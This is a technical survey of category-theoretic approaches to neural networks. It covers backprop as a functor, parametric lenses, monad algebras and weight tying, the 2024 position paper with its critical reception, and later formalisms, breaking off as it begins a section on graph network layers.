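# Categorical deep learning and category-theoretic interpretability of neural networks

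## The category theory needed, and the question put to each case

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies composition, meaning how processes join end to end and what facts about the parts imply about the whole. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane founded it in the 1940s for problems in algebraic topology, and researchers have since applied it to database theory, programming languages and quantum physics. Neural networks are an obvious further candidate because a network is a chain of functions called layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, until the whole chain does something useful.

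Since 2024, several groups have applied category theory to neural networks. In categorical deep learning, researchers describe architectures, meaning the arrangement of layers before training, and try to derive them from general principles. Other work uses category theory to define what it means to interpret a network. The practical question is whether this research has given machine learning anything it lacked, and eight cases from these years are enough to judge.

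### One small network, four definitions

A category consists of objects and arrows, also called morphisms, between them. Two arrows compose whenever the first ends at the object where the second begins. Composition is associative, so h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f, and every object has an identity arrow that leaves any arrow composed with it unchanged. In the standard example, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions.

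Consider a network that takes two numbers, a₁ and a₂, computes two intermediate numbers from them and returns one. Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, used it as their worked example. Its layers compute

h₁ = σ(p₁₁a₁ + p₁₂a₂ + b₁), h₂ = σ(p₂₁a₁ + b₂), y = σ(q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + c),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as max(0, x). The first layer has five adjustable parameters and the second has three. Now drop the formulas and keep only the wiring: three wires, labelled In, Hidden and Out, and two boxes, First (from In to Hidden) and Second (from Hidden to Out). This wiring is already a category. It has three objects and six arrows, namely the two boxes, their composite and three identities, and there is nothing numerical in it.

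A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves identities and composition, so that F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). In the example, F sends In and Hidden to the plane ℝ² and Out to the line ℝ, and it sends each box to the function that the layer computes with particular weights and constants. (If a layer had no σ and no added constants, F could send its box to a matrix, and composing boxes would become multiplying matrices.) Once F is defined on the two boxes, the composition rule determines it on the whole network. Take σ(x) = max(0, x), with p₁₁ = 1, p₁₂ = 2, p₂₁ = 3, b₂ = −1, q₁ = 1, q₂ = −1 and the other constants zero. The input (1, 1) then gives the hidden values (3, 2) and the output 1. Other weights give another functor on the same wiring, so training amounts to moving through a family of functors, which is how Gavranović (2019) described it in *Compositional Deep Learning*.

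A natural transformation α compares two functors F and G that start from the same category. It supplies one arrow α_X for every object X, such that α_Y∘F(f) = G(f)∘α_X for every arrow f from X to Y. This means that taking the step f and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then taking the step. Suppose an engineer swaps the two hidden units of the small network and rearranges the weights to match, so that the hidden values become (2, 3) and the output stays 1. The old and new networks are two functors on the same wiring. The natural transformation between them is the swap on Hidden and the identity on In and Out, and its equations express the sense in which the two networks are the same.

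The drawing of boxes and wires is a mathematical object called a string diagram. Wires are types of data and boxes are operations; boxes in a row compose in sequence, and boxes side by side run in parallel. String diagrams have exact rules, such as that sliding one box past another on a parallel wire never changes the function. The similar-looking figures common in machine learning papers are usually informal, and a reader often has to consult the code to learn what an arrow means. Weight tying, the use of the same parameters in several places, appears as a parameter wire that splits and enters two boxes. Fong and colleagues could also read from this drawing that training updates the shared parameter using the sum of the corrections coming back from both boxes.

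### Equivariance and geometric deep learning

The best-known attempt to derive architectures from principles uses symmetry. A function f is equivariant under a group of transformations when

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g and every input x, so that transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way. If a program marks the pixels that belong to a cat, moving the cat three pixels to the left should move the marks three pixels to the left. Invariance is the special case f(g·x) = f(x), which suits a program that only reports whether the picture contains a cat.

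*Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) organises a large part of the field around this equation. It starts from the domain of the data (a grid, a set, a graph, a curved surface) and its symmetries, then derives the layers that respect them. The standard example is convolution, the core operation of image-recognition networks. On a row of n pixels that wraps around at the ends, a general linear layer is a matrix with n² free entries. Requiring the matrix to commute with the one-pixel shift forces the entry in row u and column v to equal the entry in row u+1 and column v+1, so every diagonal holds a single repeated number and only n free entries remain. With four pixels, the count falls from 16 to 4. If each output may also depend only on its own pixel and the two neighbours, three weights remain however long the row is. The linear layers that commute with shifts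 are exactly the convolutions.

In categorical terms, a group is a category with a single object, whose arrows are the transformations, and an action of the group on data is a functor from that category to sets. A natural transformation between two such functors has one component, f, and its defining equation is the equivariance formula. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) start from this correspondence in *Position*. They also point out that the geometric approach is limited because every element of a group has an inverse, whereas ordinary algorithms routinely discard information. They propose generalising the approach by replacing groups with monads, which can encode many kinds of algebraic structure.

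There are two reasons to be cautious about counting a derivation as an achievement. First, engineers were using convolutional networks decades before 2021, so deriving convolution from shifts explained a design that already worked. Second, a network can often learn a symmetry from examples. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, dropped its predecessor's built-in equivariance and relied on data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the data. Built-in symmetry still helps in some settings. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) studied neural models that stand in for fluid motion too fine for a simulation's grid. Among models that see a neighbourhood of points, the rotation-equivariant network beat an ordinary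 one trained with augmentation at every dataset size. Among models that see a single point, the equivariant version did worse than the ordinary ones throughout.

### Explaining a trained network

What a network does depends on both its architecture and its weights, which are learned in training rather than chosen by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network by reverse-engineering its internal computation, finding which parts carry which information and how they combine to produce the output.

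Santos-Escriche and colleagues, for example, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to classify three-dimensional shapes given as clouds of points, and asked how the networks came to ignore rotation. A transformer compares points using attention scores, and in their model the score for points xᵢ and xⱼ is proportional to xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to an inner product, and rotating the whole cloud does not change it. A weaker condition is enough, because attention depends only on differences between the scores in a row. In a model trained on 16 rotated copies of each shape, the researchers found that attention patterns barely changed when they rotated shapes the model had never seen. Stable patterns alone would not explain how the model became invariant to rotation, so they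 also trained stripped-down models containing just the modules involved, and confirmed that these could become invariant.

Such after-the-fact explanation differs from building a model that people can read from the start. A short list of rules, or a weighted sum of named quantities such as age and blood pressure, needs no reverse-engineering because its parts have meanings before training begins. Categorical work on interpretation covers both situations, but they require different evidence, since a readable model has to perform well enough that someone would use it, while an explanation of an existing model has to be true of that model. A string diagram alone doesn't establish either. In the small network above, the diagram and its functor specify the computation exactly, but the wire labelled Hidden still means nothing to a human reader. Definitions of interpretability in this literature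 therefore also attach human concepts to the parts of a compositional model, which is a diagram together with its functor.

### Category theory in machine learning before 2024

The current literature largely grew out of *Backprop as Functor*, which formalised supervised learning, the fitting of a function to examples of inputs paired with correct outputs. Fong and colleagues asked whether a learning algorithm for functions from A to B and one for functions from B to C combine into an algorithm for functions from A to C. As usually stated, they do not. Given an example (a, c), the second algorithm can train on the first one's output paired with c, but the first has no target in B. Fong and colleagues supplied this target by adding a request function, which sends back the value in B that would have served the second algorithm better. A learner then has four parts (a parameter space, a function,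 an update rule and a request function), and learners form a category.

Their main theorem gives a functor into this category from Para, whose arrows are functions with explicit parameters. The functor turns each differentiable function into the learner that trains it by gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small steps in the direction that most reduces the error. Because it is a functor, composing the layers and then deriving the training rule gives the same result as deriving a rule for each layer and composing the rules. This agreement is backpropagation, the standard method of passing corrections backwards through a network, and its proof relies mainly on the chain rule of calculus. The algorithm was already decades old, but the theorem added an exact statement of why it works piece by piece, however the network is divided into parts.

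The theorem also required a certain derivative of the error function to be invertible, which rules out common choices such as absolute error. And the functor was not well defined, since it could send two descriptions of the same parametrised function to different learners. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) fixed both problems by modelling each component of training, including the network, the error function and the learning rate, as a parametric lens. A parametric lens has a forward function, a backward function that carries corrections, and a separate wire for parameters. The paper treated optimisers, the rules that turn corrections into new parameters, as operations on the parameter wire, and covered widely used ones such as Adam and Nesterov momentum.

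Moving an optimiser from the parameter wire to the input wire yields deep dreaming, a known technique that alters an image until a trained network detects, say, a cat in it. The same scheme covers circuits that compute with zeros and ones, where ordinary calculus does not apply. Cruttwell and colleagues also noted that they had found no published example of deep dreaming with the softmax cross-entropy error function, although it seemed the more natural choice. This is a small example of a general scheme exposing an untried combination, but they did not report trying it.

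Gavranović's 2019 master's thesis had gone further towards new designs. It represented a system of several networks as a category and required certain composites to be equal. For example, translating a picture of a horse into one of a zebra and back should return the original. Gavranović generalised this requirement from an existing system, CycleGAN, and proposed a new architecture that learns to remove objects from images and insert them without matched before-and-after pictures. He tested the architecture on three datasets.

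By March 2024, a doctoral thesis had brought these strands together. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (Gavranović, 2024) presents a single framework for differentiation, architectures, optimisers and supervised learning, intended for programmers to implement directly. Gavranović also divides applied category theory into Type 1 fields, where the mathematics only describes structure that practitioners already had, and Type 2 fields, where it gives them something new. He calls categorical deep learning "a borderline Type 2 field", which can describe a great deal but is short of new insights. This programme did not include work on interpretation. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (Crescenzi, 2024), a survey organised around four strands of the subject, also left out categorical approaches to explainable AI.

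### Three possible outcomes

Gavranović's division is a good start, but "something new" can mean either a design or a discovery here, so three outcomes are worth separating.

The first is a new architecture or algorithm. It must be something nobody was using before, it must have come out of the categorical derivation, and someone must have built and tested it. Showing that a framework includes a known network as a special case does not qualify. The test must also include a fair baseline. For a network with built-in symmetry, that means an ordinary network trained with augmentation, because the fluid-modelling results above show that a correctly derived network can still perform worse. *Backprop as Functor* does not meet this standard. The object-removal architecture of 2019 comes closer, though it resembles CycleGAN and a skeptic could reasonably ask how much of the idea needed functors.

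The second outcome is new knowledge about a trained model. The evidence for it is a claim about a particular network that could have turned out false, and a check of that claim, such as altering an internal value and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. The rotation study meets this standard using linear algebra and classical invariant theory. A definition of what counts as an explanation meets it only after someone has applied the definition to a trained network and learned something.

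Everything else is redescription, which states a known design or result in a new language without adding a design, a prediction or a finding. Redescription can still be useful, because exact language helps people catch mistakes. For example, the flaw in the 2017 theorem, since repaired, came to light once Cruttwell and colleagues kept explicit track of changes of parameters. That error was in the categorical literature itself, so the benefit to working engineers was slight. Composition rules also support type checking. In the small network, Second accepts two numbers, so if the layer before it outputs three, software can reject the combination before running anything. Gavranović and colleagues acknowledge that mainstream packages already do some of this by treating networks as pure functions. To improve on those packages, a categorical tool would have to catch errors that they miss.

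Software is the most concrete benefit so far. In the Python library that accompanied the 2021 paper, a standard layer is the composite of three primitives (a linear map, an added constant and an activation function), and the backward pass follows automatically from the composition rule. A new optimiser requires only one new lens. The library matched the accuracy of Keras, a widely used package, on a standard handwritten-digit recognition test. A correct redescription should produce equal accuracy, so this result cannot count towards either of the other two outcomes.

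## Architectures as algebras of monads: the 2024 position paper

The parametric lenses of 2021 describe how a network trains, whatever its layers are, but not how to choose the layers. Gavranović took up that problem with Paul Lessard, a colleague at the company Symbolica, and four researchers at Google DeepMind. Their work appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which argues for a direction a field should take. They propose monads and their algebras as a single theory of architectures. They first restate equivariance using a monad, then replace the group with structures from computer science such as lists, and finally add trainable parameters.

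### Constraints and implementations

Engineers specify networks in two ways. They can state a constraint the network must satisfy, for example that shifting the input shifts the output. Or they can write the program, a sequence of operations on arrays in a package such as PyTorch or JAX.

To turn a constraint into a program, someone has to solve the equation for the layers that satisfy it. People have done this for permutations of a graph's nodes and for rotations and other rigid motions of three-dimensional space, and have packaged the solutions in software libraries. A constraint is of little use to an engineer when nobody knows how to solve its equation. A program specifies everything the network computes, but for all but the simplest programs, it is hard to prove from the code that the network respects a given constraint.

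Gavranović and colleagues argue that a general theory of architectures must use the same mathematical object to specify the constraints on an architecture and to guide its implementation. Group theory is currently used for the constraints, while the implementation draws on functional programming, which builds programs from functions without side effects. They propose category theory as a way to generalise both.

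### Equivariance restated with a monad

A monad on sets is a functor M from sets to sets together with two natural transformations, the unit and the multiplication. For each set X, the unit maps X to M(X), and the multiplication maps M(M(X)) to M(X). The multiplication must be associative, with the unit as its identity.

For a group G, the group action monad sends a set X to G × X, the set of pairs (g, x). Each pair is best read as a pending instruction to apply g to x. The unit turns x into (e, x), where e is the identity of G. The multiplication merges two nested instructions into one, turning (g, (h, x)) into (gh, x).

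An algebra of the monad supplies the missing execution. It consists of a set A and a function a from M(A) to A that satisfies two laws:

a(e, x) = x and a(g, a(h, x)) = a(gh, x).

Doing nothing changes nothing, and applying h and then g is the same as applying gh. These are exactly the axioms of a group action, so the algebras of this monad are the actions of G. An algebra homomorphism from (A, a) to (B, b) is a function f such that

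f∘a = b∘M(f).

The left side of the equation runs the instruction and then applies f to the result, while the right side applies f to the data inside the instruction and then runs it. For the group action monad, the equation becomes f(g·x) = g·f(x), which is equivariance.

So far only the vocabulary has changed. Gavranović (2024) called this change "in many ways, a trivial step" in his April 2024 talk *Categorical Deep Learning*. He argued that its value is in showing which assumptions one can drop.

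Turning the equation into a layer requires choosing the category in which f lives. If the objects are vector spaces and the arrows are linear maps, f is a matrix, and the equation restricts its entries. The smallest example in the paper has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a group whose only transformation besides the identity swaps them. Let W be the matrix with rows (w₁, w₂) and (w₃, w₄). Swapping the pixels and then applying W gives

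(w₁x₂ + w₂x₁, w₃x₂ + w₄x₁).

Applying W and then swapping gives

(w₃x₁ + w₄x₂, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

The two agree for every input only if w₁ = w₄ and w₂ = w₃. The matrix therefore has the form [[a, b], [b, a]], with two independent weights instead of four, and applying it is convolution on a row of two pixels.

Invariance works the same way, except that the group does nothing to the output. The equation then forces w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄, so the outputs are w₁(x₁ + x₂) and w₃(x₁ + x₂). These can differ because w₁ and w₃ can differ, although the paper mistakenly concludes that both output pixels have the same value. The layer keeps no information about the input pixels except their sum.

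An appendix applies the template to three published families of networks: graph neural networks, networks for data on a sphere, and convolutional networks for general groups. For a graph with n nodes, the group consists of the permutations of the nodes. A permutation matrix P rearranges the node features X into PX and the adjacency matrix A, which records the edges, into PAPᵀ. Homomorphisms between such algebras are the permutation-equivariant functions that graph neural networks are built on. In all three cases, Gavranović and colleagues write down the constraint but leave solving it to the earlier papers that introduced the networks, so the gap between constraint and implementation is as large as it was in geometric deep learning.

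Monads also allow operations that have no inverse. The construction G × X needs only an associative multiplication and an identity, so G can be a monoid, which is a group without the requirement that every element be reversible. For example, an operation on the two pixels could erase the second one, turning (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, 0). Erasing twice is the same as erasing once, and no group contains this operation because it can't be undone. A matrix W commutes with it only if w₂ = w₃ = 0, which again reduces four weights to two and makes each output depend only on the corresponding pixel.

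### Lists, trees and machines

Much of computer science concerns data that a program builds up piece by piece, and for such data even the monad laws are unnecessary. An algebra for an endofunctor F (a functor from a category to itself) is an object X with an arrow from F(X) to X, and it doesn't have to satisfy any equations.

Lists come from the endofunctor F(X) = 1 + A × X, where 1 is a set with a single element, + means "either one or the other", and A is the set of possible entries. The formula matches the structure of a list, which is either empty or an entry followed by another list. The constructors for these two cases, which programmers call Nil and Cons, make the set of all lists an algebra of F. Any other algebra of F consists of a set X, a starting value r₀ in X, and a step function r₁ that takes an entry and an element of X and returns an element of X.

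A homomorphism f from lists to such an algebra has to satisfy two equations:

f(Nil) = r₀

f(Cons(h, t)) = r₁(h, f(t)).

The function f maps the empty list to the starting value. For any other list, with first entry h and remainder t, f processes t and then combines the result with h. Functional programmers call such a function a fold.

For example, let the starting value be 0, and let the step take an entry h and a running value s to h + s/2. The fold of the list [1, 2, 3] starts from the right. The entry 3 gives 3 + 0/2 = 3, the entry 2 gives 2 + 3/2 = 3.5, and the entry 1 gives the final result, 1 + 3.5/2 = 2.75. If we add a 4 to the front of the list, we can compute the new result, 4 + 2.75/2 = 5.375, without revisiting the old entries.

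When Gavranović and colleagues say that the fold equations generalise equivariance, they mean this predictability. An equivariant function responds in a known way when a group element acts on its input, and a fold responds in a known way when its input gains an entry, which is not a group action.

The two cases differ in what training adjusts. In the two-pixel example, the actions on input and output were fixed, and the homomorphism still had two free weights to learn. For lists, choosing r₀ and r₁ completely determines the homomorphism f, because the algebra of lists is initial, meaning that it has exactly one homomorphism to every other algebra of F. Training therefore has to adjust the target algebra, whose step function r₁ serves as the network's repeating cell.

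Binary trees with data at their leaves come from F(X) = A + X², since each tree is either a leaf or a pair of subtrees. The corresponding fold uses one function for leaves and another to combine the results from two subtrees. Reversing the arrow to run from X to F(X) gives a coalgebra. Algebras describe computations that consume finite data and stop, whereas coalgebras describe processes that can run indefinitely, such as a server. One example of a coalgebra is a Mealy machine, an automaton that takes an input in each state and produces an output and a new state.

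| Endofunctor F(X) | Data structure or machine | Corresponding network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + A × X | List | Recurrent network that reads a sequence and returns one state |
| A + X² | Binary tree | Recursive network that combines values up a tree |
| O × X | Infinite stream of outputs | Recurrent network that generates a sequence from a starting state |
| I → O × X | Mealy machine | Full recurrent network, with an input and an output at every step |

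In a simple linear version of the stream, the state is a number x, the output is ux, and the next state is vx. The coalgebra equations then force the outputs to be ux, uvx, uv²x and so on. A general linear map from one number to an infinite sequence has infinitely many weights, but here u and v determine them all.

Gavranović and colleagues remark that the last row of the table makes recurrent networks "learnable Mealy machines", a view they say the literature seldom advocates. They credit the match between folds and recurrent networks to Christopher Olah, who conjectured it in a 2015 blog post using the language of functional programming. Recurrent networks were in wide use well before the blog post or the paper.

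### Parameters, copying and tied weights

Linear maps can't describe most of what real networks do. A recurrent cell usually contains nonlinear functions, and its weights change during training. Gavranović and colleagues therefore work in Para, the setting that Fong and colleagues used for supervised learning. An arrow from A to B in Para is a pair (P, f), where P is a set of parameters and f is a function from P × A to B. Composing (P, f) with (Q, g) gives the function g(q, f(p, x)), whose parameters lie in Q × P, so each layer keeps its own weights by default.

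Para is a 2-category, so it also has arrows between arrows, called 2-arrows. A 2-arrow from (P, f) to (P′, f′) is a function r from P′ to P such that f′(p′, x) = f(r(p′), x). It is called a reparameterisation because it turns f into f′ by using r to supply the parameters of f. For example, the function q·(p·x) multiplies x by one weight and then by another, and the copy map Δ(w) = (w, w) reparameterises it to w²x. This is weight tying, expressed as an operation on the parameters that leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

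Using the list endofunctor in Para requires a rule for moving a parameter past it, called a strength. For lists, the rule turns (p, (h, s)) into (h, (p, s)) and drops p if the list is empty. For trees, it turns (p, (l, r)) into ((p, l), (p, r)), so both subtrees receive the same parameter. An algebra of the list endofunctor in Para then consists of a set S of hidden states, an initial state that may depend on the parameter, and a function from P × A × S to S. The function is a recurrent cell. (For the tree case, the formula printed in the paper combines a leaf's data with two subtrees in one step. That would fit trees with data at their internal nodes, which come from a different endofunctor, 1 + A × X².)

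A cell processes one entry, so the remaining task is to unroll it along a whole list. The earlier fold shows what happens to the weights. Replace the fixed factor 1/2 with a trainable weight, so that the step becomes h + ws, and keep the starting value at 0. The homomorphism equation compares two ways of computing the result for [1, 2, 3]:

- Fold the remainder [2, 3] using a weight p, which gives 2 + 3p, then apply the cell to the entry 1 using a weight q. The result is 1 + 2q + 3pq.
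- Fold the whole list using a single weight w. The result is 1 + 2w + 3w².

These cannot be equal as arrows of Para, because the first has two parameters and the second has one. The copy map relates them, since setting p = q = w turns the first into the second. With w = 1/2, both give 2.75, as before. Mathematicians call an equation lax when a 2-arrow from one side to the other replaces equality. Here the 2-arrow is the weight tying of an ordinary recurrent network, which uses the same cell at every step.

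The same example illustrates Fong and colleagues' rule that a shared parameter receives the sum of the corrections. At p = q = 1/2, the first expression changes at the rate 2 + 3p = 3.5 as q varies and at the rate 3q = 1.5 as p varies. At w = 1/2, the tied expression changes at the rate 2 + 6w = 5, which is the sum of those two rates.

### What the paper proves and what it hopes for

The main theorem concerns lax algebras of a monad in Para. An ordinary algebra must satisfy the two laws given earlier for group actions, one about doing nothing and one about doing two things in succession. If the execution function a depends on a parameter from P, the two sides of each law take different parameters. In the first law, one side uses P and the other uses no parameter. In the second, one side executes a single merged instruction and uses P, while the other executes two instructions and uses P ×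 P. A lax algebra therefore needs two reparameterisations, ε from P to the one-element set and δ from P to P × P.

Gavranović and colleagues prove that P, with δ and ε, is a comonoid. This means that duplicating a parameter and then discarding either copy returns the original, and that making three copies gives the same result whichever of the first two copies is duplicated again. They call checking these laws tedious but straightforward and do not write it out. The theorem shows that the algebra laws require the copying in their account of weight tying, so it did not have to be added separately.

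For ordinary sets of weights, the theorem covers only literal copying, because that is the only comonoid on a set. If δ(p) = (u(p), v(p)), discarding the second copy must return p, so u(p) = p, and discarding the first gives v(p) = p. Engineers sometimes tie weights in other ways, such as using a matrix for compression and its transpose for reconstruction in an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. The map from W to (W, Wᵀ) is a valid reparameterisation in Para, but it is not a comonoid, so the theorem does not cover it. The result is more informative in categories where copying is restricted, but the paper works out no example of a network in one.

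The general step from a cell to an unrolled network remains a conjecture. For the case without parameters, Max Kelly showed in 1980 how to apply an endofunctor repeatedly until it stabilises, which under suitable conditions produces a monad with the same algebras, called the free monad. For the list endofunctor, the free monad contains unfinished lists, which may end in a placeholder where more could follow. Gavranović and colleagues expect a parametric version of this construction to turn every recurrent, recursive or similar cell into its full network. In the main text they present recurrent networks as lax algebras of free parametric monads, but in the appendix they label the required equivalence a conjecture. They support it by writing out the unrolling of each type of cell, and for the network that reads a list, they verify that the copy map is the right 2-arrow.

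Gavranović and colleagues also take the position that algebra in Para will supply formal criteria for when weight tying is correct and will inform the design of new architectures. They hypothesise that networks could learn verifiably correct arguments or code, and that choosing algebras for a network's inputs and outputs could restrict it to well-typed functions. They also hope to explain the choice of nonlinear functions, which geometric deep learning usually leaves unexplained, and to control the kinds of argument a network can use, which would help people check it for bias. The paper contains no experiments, so it supports none of these claims with a trained network or a comparison with a baseline.

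The criterion for weight tying is the closest of them to a testable result. To be useful, it would have to rule out some scheme that an engineer might plausibly try and show what goes wrong when that scheme is used. The paper includes only well-known schemes, all of which pass. By the standard in the previous section, the paper contributes a theorem about parameters and a redescription of existing networks, but no new architectures yet.

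### What "all architectures" covers

The full title is *Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*. A footnote clarifies that this means an algebraic "theory of all architectures", since "algebraic theory" also has a narrower technical meaning in mathematics. The abstract makes the more modest claim of recovering many architectures.

In one sense the claim is true but not very informative, because any network is a function with parameters and therefore an arrow in Para. Para is a suitable language for describing architectures, but it gives an engineer no reason to prefer one arrow to another.

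The claim is more interesting if it means that the theory derives each architecture from a principle. The paper does this for linear equivariant layers, where the constraint removes weights, and for recurrent and recursive networks, where the shape of the data determines how the cell repeats. The theory does not determine what the cell computes, because the fold equations hold for both the step h + ws and the gated cells that engineers use in practice.

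Attention, the core of the transformer, is the hardest case for the claim. The paper mentions it only in the introduction, among the successes of geometric deep learning, as an instance of permutation-equivariant learning on graphs. Because the group action monad reproduces all of geometric deep learning, attention counts as covered. This argument is correct but limited. In attention, each position takes a weighted average over all positions, with weights computed from the data. The average does not depend on the order of the positions, so permuting the inputs permutes the outputs in the same way.

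But a great many functions are permutation equivariant. If each position holds a single number, the linear layers that commute with every permutation are those that give each position a times its own value plus b times the sum of the others. For two positions, this is the matrix [[a, b], [b, a]] from the pixel example. Attention is not one of these layers because its weights depend on the data, which makes it nonlinear, so solving the linear constraint cannot produce it. Attention is permutation equivariant, but the constraint does not lead to the comparison of queries with keys or to the normalisation of the scores.

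Language models add information about each word's position, and many use a mask that prevents a word from attending to later ones. They are then no longer equivariant to permuting the words alone. One can restore equivariance by treating the mask as the adjacency matrix of a graph and permuting both it and the position information along with the words, but the constraint then no longer expresses the idea that word order is irrelevant.

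In his talk, Gavranović raised the related difficulty that attention challenges the usual approach of building prior knowledge into a network's structure. Transformers learn some symmetries from data, as the rotation study by Santos-Escriche and colleagues later showed in detail. If a network can learn the structure a theory would have built in, the theory has to identify structures that networks fail to learn.

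### Objections and replies

Early readers in the category theory community were enthusiastic. CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024), a blog post from within weeks of the preprint, suggested that the paper could be a turning point for applied category theory. The post's main example was source code, where it said one could build a given programming language's grammar into an architecture in "a virtually mechanical way".

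In a small version of the example, an expression is either a number or the sum of two expressions. The grammar is the endofunctor A + X², and the derived network has one learned function for numbers and one for sums, which it applies up the expression's tree. If the language also has products, the endofunctor becomes A + X² + X², and the network gains a third function. The procedure is mechanical, but it produces a recursive network, and Richard Socher and colleagues had already applied such networks to the parse trees of English sentences in 2013. The post did not offer an experiment to test whether the procedure gives better models of code than a transformer trained on plain text.

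In its post, the CyberCat Institute also proposed a use in AI safety. Designers would choose an architecture that guarantees the system will act on preferences they have specified, whatever it learns. The institute acknowledged that this guarantee could only be as good as the system's internal model of the world, and described the idea as a pitch for an unfunded project.

Other readers were more reserved. Kimmey (2024), in *Discussion*, a thread on a forum for category theorists, asked what the community thought of the work. The mathematician John Baez replied that the paper was "not a recipe for machine learning" but a sketch of a plan. He said that much of it is an introduction to category theory, and that nobody could study it and then quickly start applying the subject. He expected the team to need at least a year or two to get commercially applicable results. Baez was sympathetic to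 the aim. He had worked for about 14 years on applying categories to modelling, and the project only took off once he began working with epidemiologists and computer scientists.

Some category theorists worried that publicity around the paper would tie their subject to inflated expectations about AI. Gavranović called this "a justified concern" in the thread where he announced his thesis and the paper, and said he was trying to keep the work grounded. He also wrote that the team was still trying to figure out many parts of the theory, and he invited others to contribute.

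A more technical objection came from outside the field, in the LessWrong discussion *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*. One commenter appealed to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use more computing power have tended to beat methods with built-in human knowledge. Another replied that the lesson does not strictly apply as long as the approach scales with computing power, because networks with categorical structure still learn from data.

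That condition is a serious one for folds. In the example above, computing 2.75 requires first computing 3.5, so a long list requires a long chain of steps, whereas attention can process all positions of a training text at once. A linear step such as h + ws avoids the problem because neighbouring steps can be merged in advance, which allows different parts of the list to be processed in parallel, but a general nonlinear step does not allow this. The list endofunctor is the same in both cases, so the algebra does not show which network scales.

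Gavranović answered the scaling argument by pointing to what transformers fail to learn. In the comments on *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (Baez, 2024), a blog post about openings at Symbolica, he wrote that transformers learn the symmetries of group actions but fail on structured recursion, the kind of processing that folds and unfolds describe. He added that researchers usually attempt such tasks without rigorously defining the algorithm or structure involved. In the forum thread, he wrote that a transformer might learn a recursive procedure for 10 or perhaps 20 steps, but it eventually breaks down.

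The reply is good in principle, because it identifies a structure that models might not learn from data alone. But its evidence came from models of 2023 and early 2024, which later systems have since surpassed, and concerned only transformers' failures at recursion. The position paper did not test a network derived from an endofunctor, so it did not show that one would succeed at the same task with the same resources.

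In June 2025, a reader returned to the comments under Baez's post and asked which concrete machine learning problems category theory was solving. Baez answered that he thought it was better at solving abstract problems in machine learning, and linked to a list of projects.

### Later general formalisms

Researchers have continued to propose general categorical frameworks. The broadest is in *Rethinking AI*, where the computer scientist Sridhar Mahadevan (2026) proposes categories and functors as a new theoretical foundation for artificial intelligence as a whole. He builds on earlier work that recast causal inference and generative models in categorical terms. Two other papers from 2026 are narrower and prove results directly related to the themes of the position paper.

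In *Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors*, Pugh, Grundy and colleagues (2026) treat an architecture as a theory in the logician's sense, a list of symbols and axioms. A model of a theory is any concrete structure that satisfies its axioms. They show that every dense feed-forward architecture, in which each unit connects to all units of the next layer, has a theory whose models are exactly the networks of that architecture, one for each choice of weights. The theory includes the arithmetic of floating-point numbers, the finite-precision numbers that computers use. A functor connects this theory to a second one that describes datasets of inputs and outputs, and running a network amounts to extracting the dataset it contains.

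Weight tying becomes an additional axiom. Adding the equations w₁ = w₄ and w₂ = w₃ to the theory of a layer with two inputs and two outputs leaves only the layers with matrices of the form [[a, b], [b, a]]. An equation that sets a weight to zero removes a connection, so sparse and convolutional networks are also included. Pugh and colleagues prove that any finite collection of such equations works. This result is firmer than the conjecture about unrolling, but it covers a simpler class of networks. It also explains less, because the designer has to supply the equations, whereas in the position paper they follow from the symmetry.

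Pugh and colleagues would ultimately like to describe training as well, by obtaining the trained network as a Kan extension, a standard categorical construction that extends a functor in the best possible way. They acknowledge that the 2-arrows in their framework are probably unsuitable for this, so their proved results cover running networks but not training them.

Ramírez Ovalle (2026), in *From Categorized Neural Architectures to Subexponential Proof Theory*, pursues the hope that architectures have their own logics. In ordinary logic, one may use an assumption several times or leave it unused. Linear logic forbids both, and subexponential logics permit them separately for different kinds of assumption. Ramírez Ovalle labels each input of a network with a zone and lists which zones allow copying and which allow discarding. These labels and permissions determine a system of proof rules.

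The worked example has two blocks. The first computes a hidden value from a stored memory, some retrieved context and a current observation, and the second computes the output from the hidden value and the memory. Since both blocks use the memory, the network has to copy it. Ramírez Ovalle allows copying and discarding for the memory, only copying for the retrieved context, and neither for the observation. The resulting logic has exactly the rules that correspond to these permissions. He proves that every derivation in the logic matches a diagram that the permissions allow. He also proves that anything provable in the logic can be proved without intermediate lemmas, which is a standard sign of a well-behaved logic.

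Ramírez Ovalle states that this is not a logic of all architectures or a full logic of transformers, and he distinguishes his aim from the universal algebra that Gavranović and colleagues seek. Another limitation is that the designer has to declare any restrictions on copying and discarding vectors, because the mathematics of the network imposes none. In the example, the network uses the retrieved context only once, yet the declaration permits copying it. The rules of the logic therefore reflect the designer's declarations, and learning how a trained model treats its memory still requires examining its weights.

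## Graph network layers derived from categorical conditions

The position paper left open whether its algebra can produce a layer worth training. Andrew Dudzik, Tamara von Glehn and Petar Veličković, who co-wrote that paper, had tried something similar on a smaller scale the year before with Razvan Pascanu. In *Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles* (2023), they worked out algebraic conditions on networks that process graphs, derived a new layer from those conditions and tested how well it learned.

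### Message passing and its wasted updates

A graph neural network stores a list of numbers, the state, for every node of a graph. It updates the states by message passing. At each layer, node u computes

x′ᵤ = φ(xᵤ, ⊕ᵥ ψ(xᵤ, xᵥ)),

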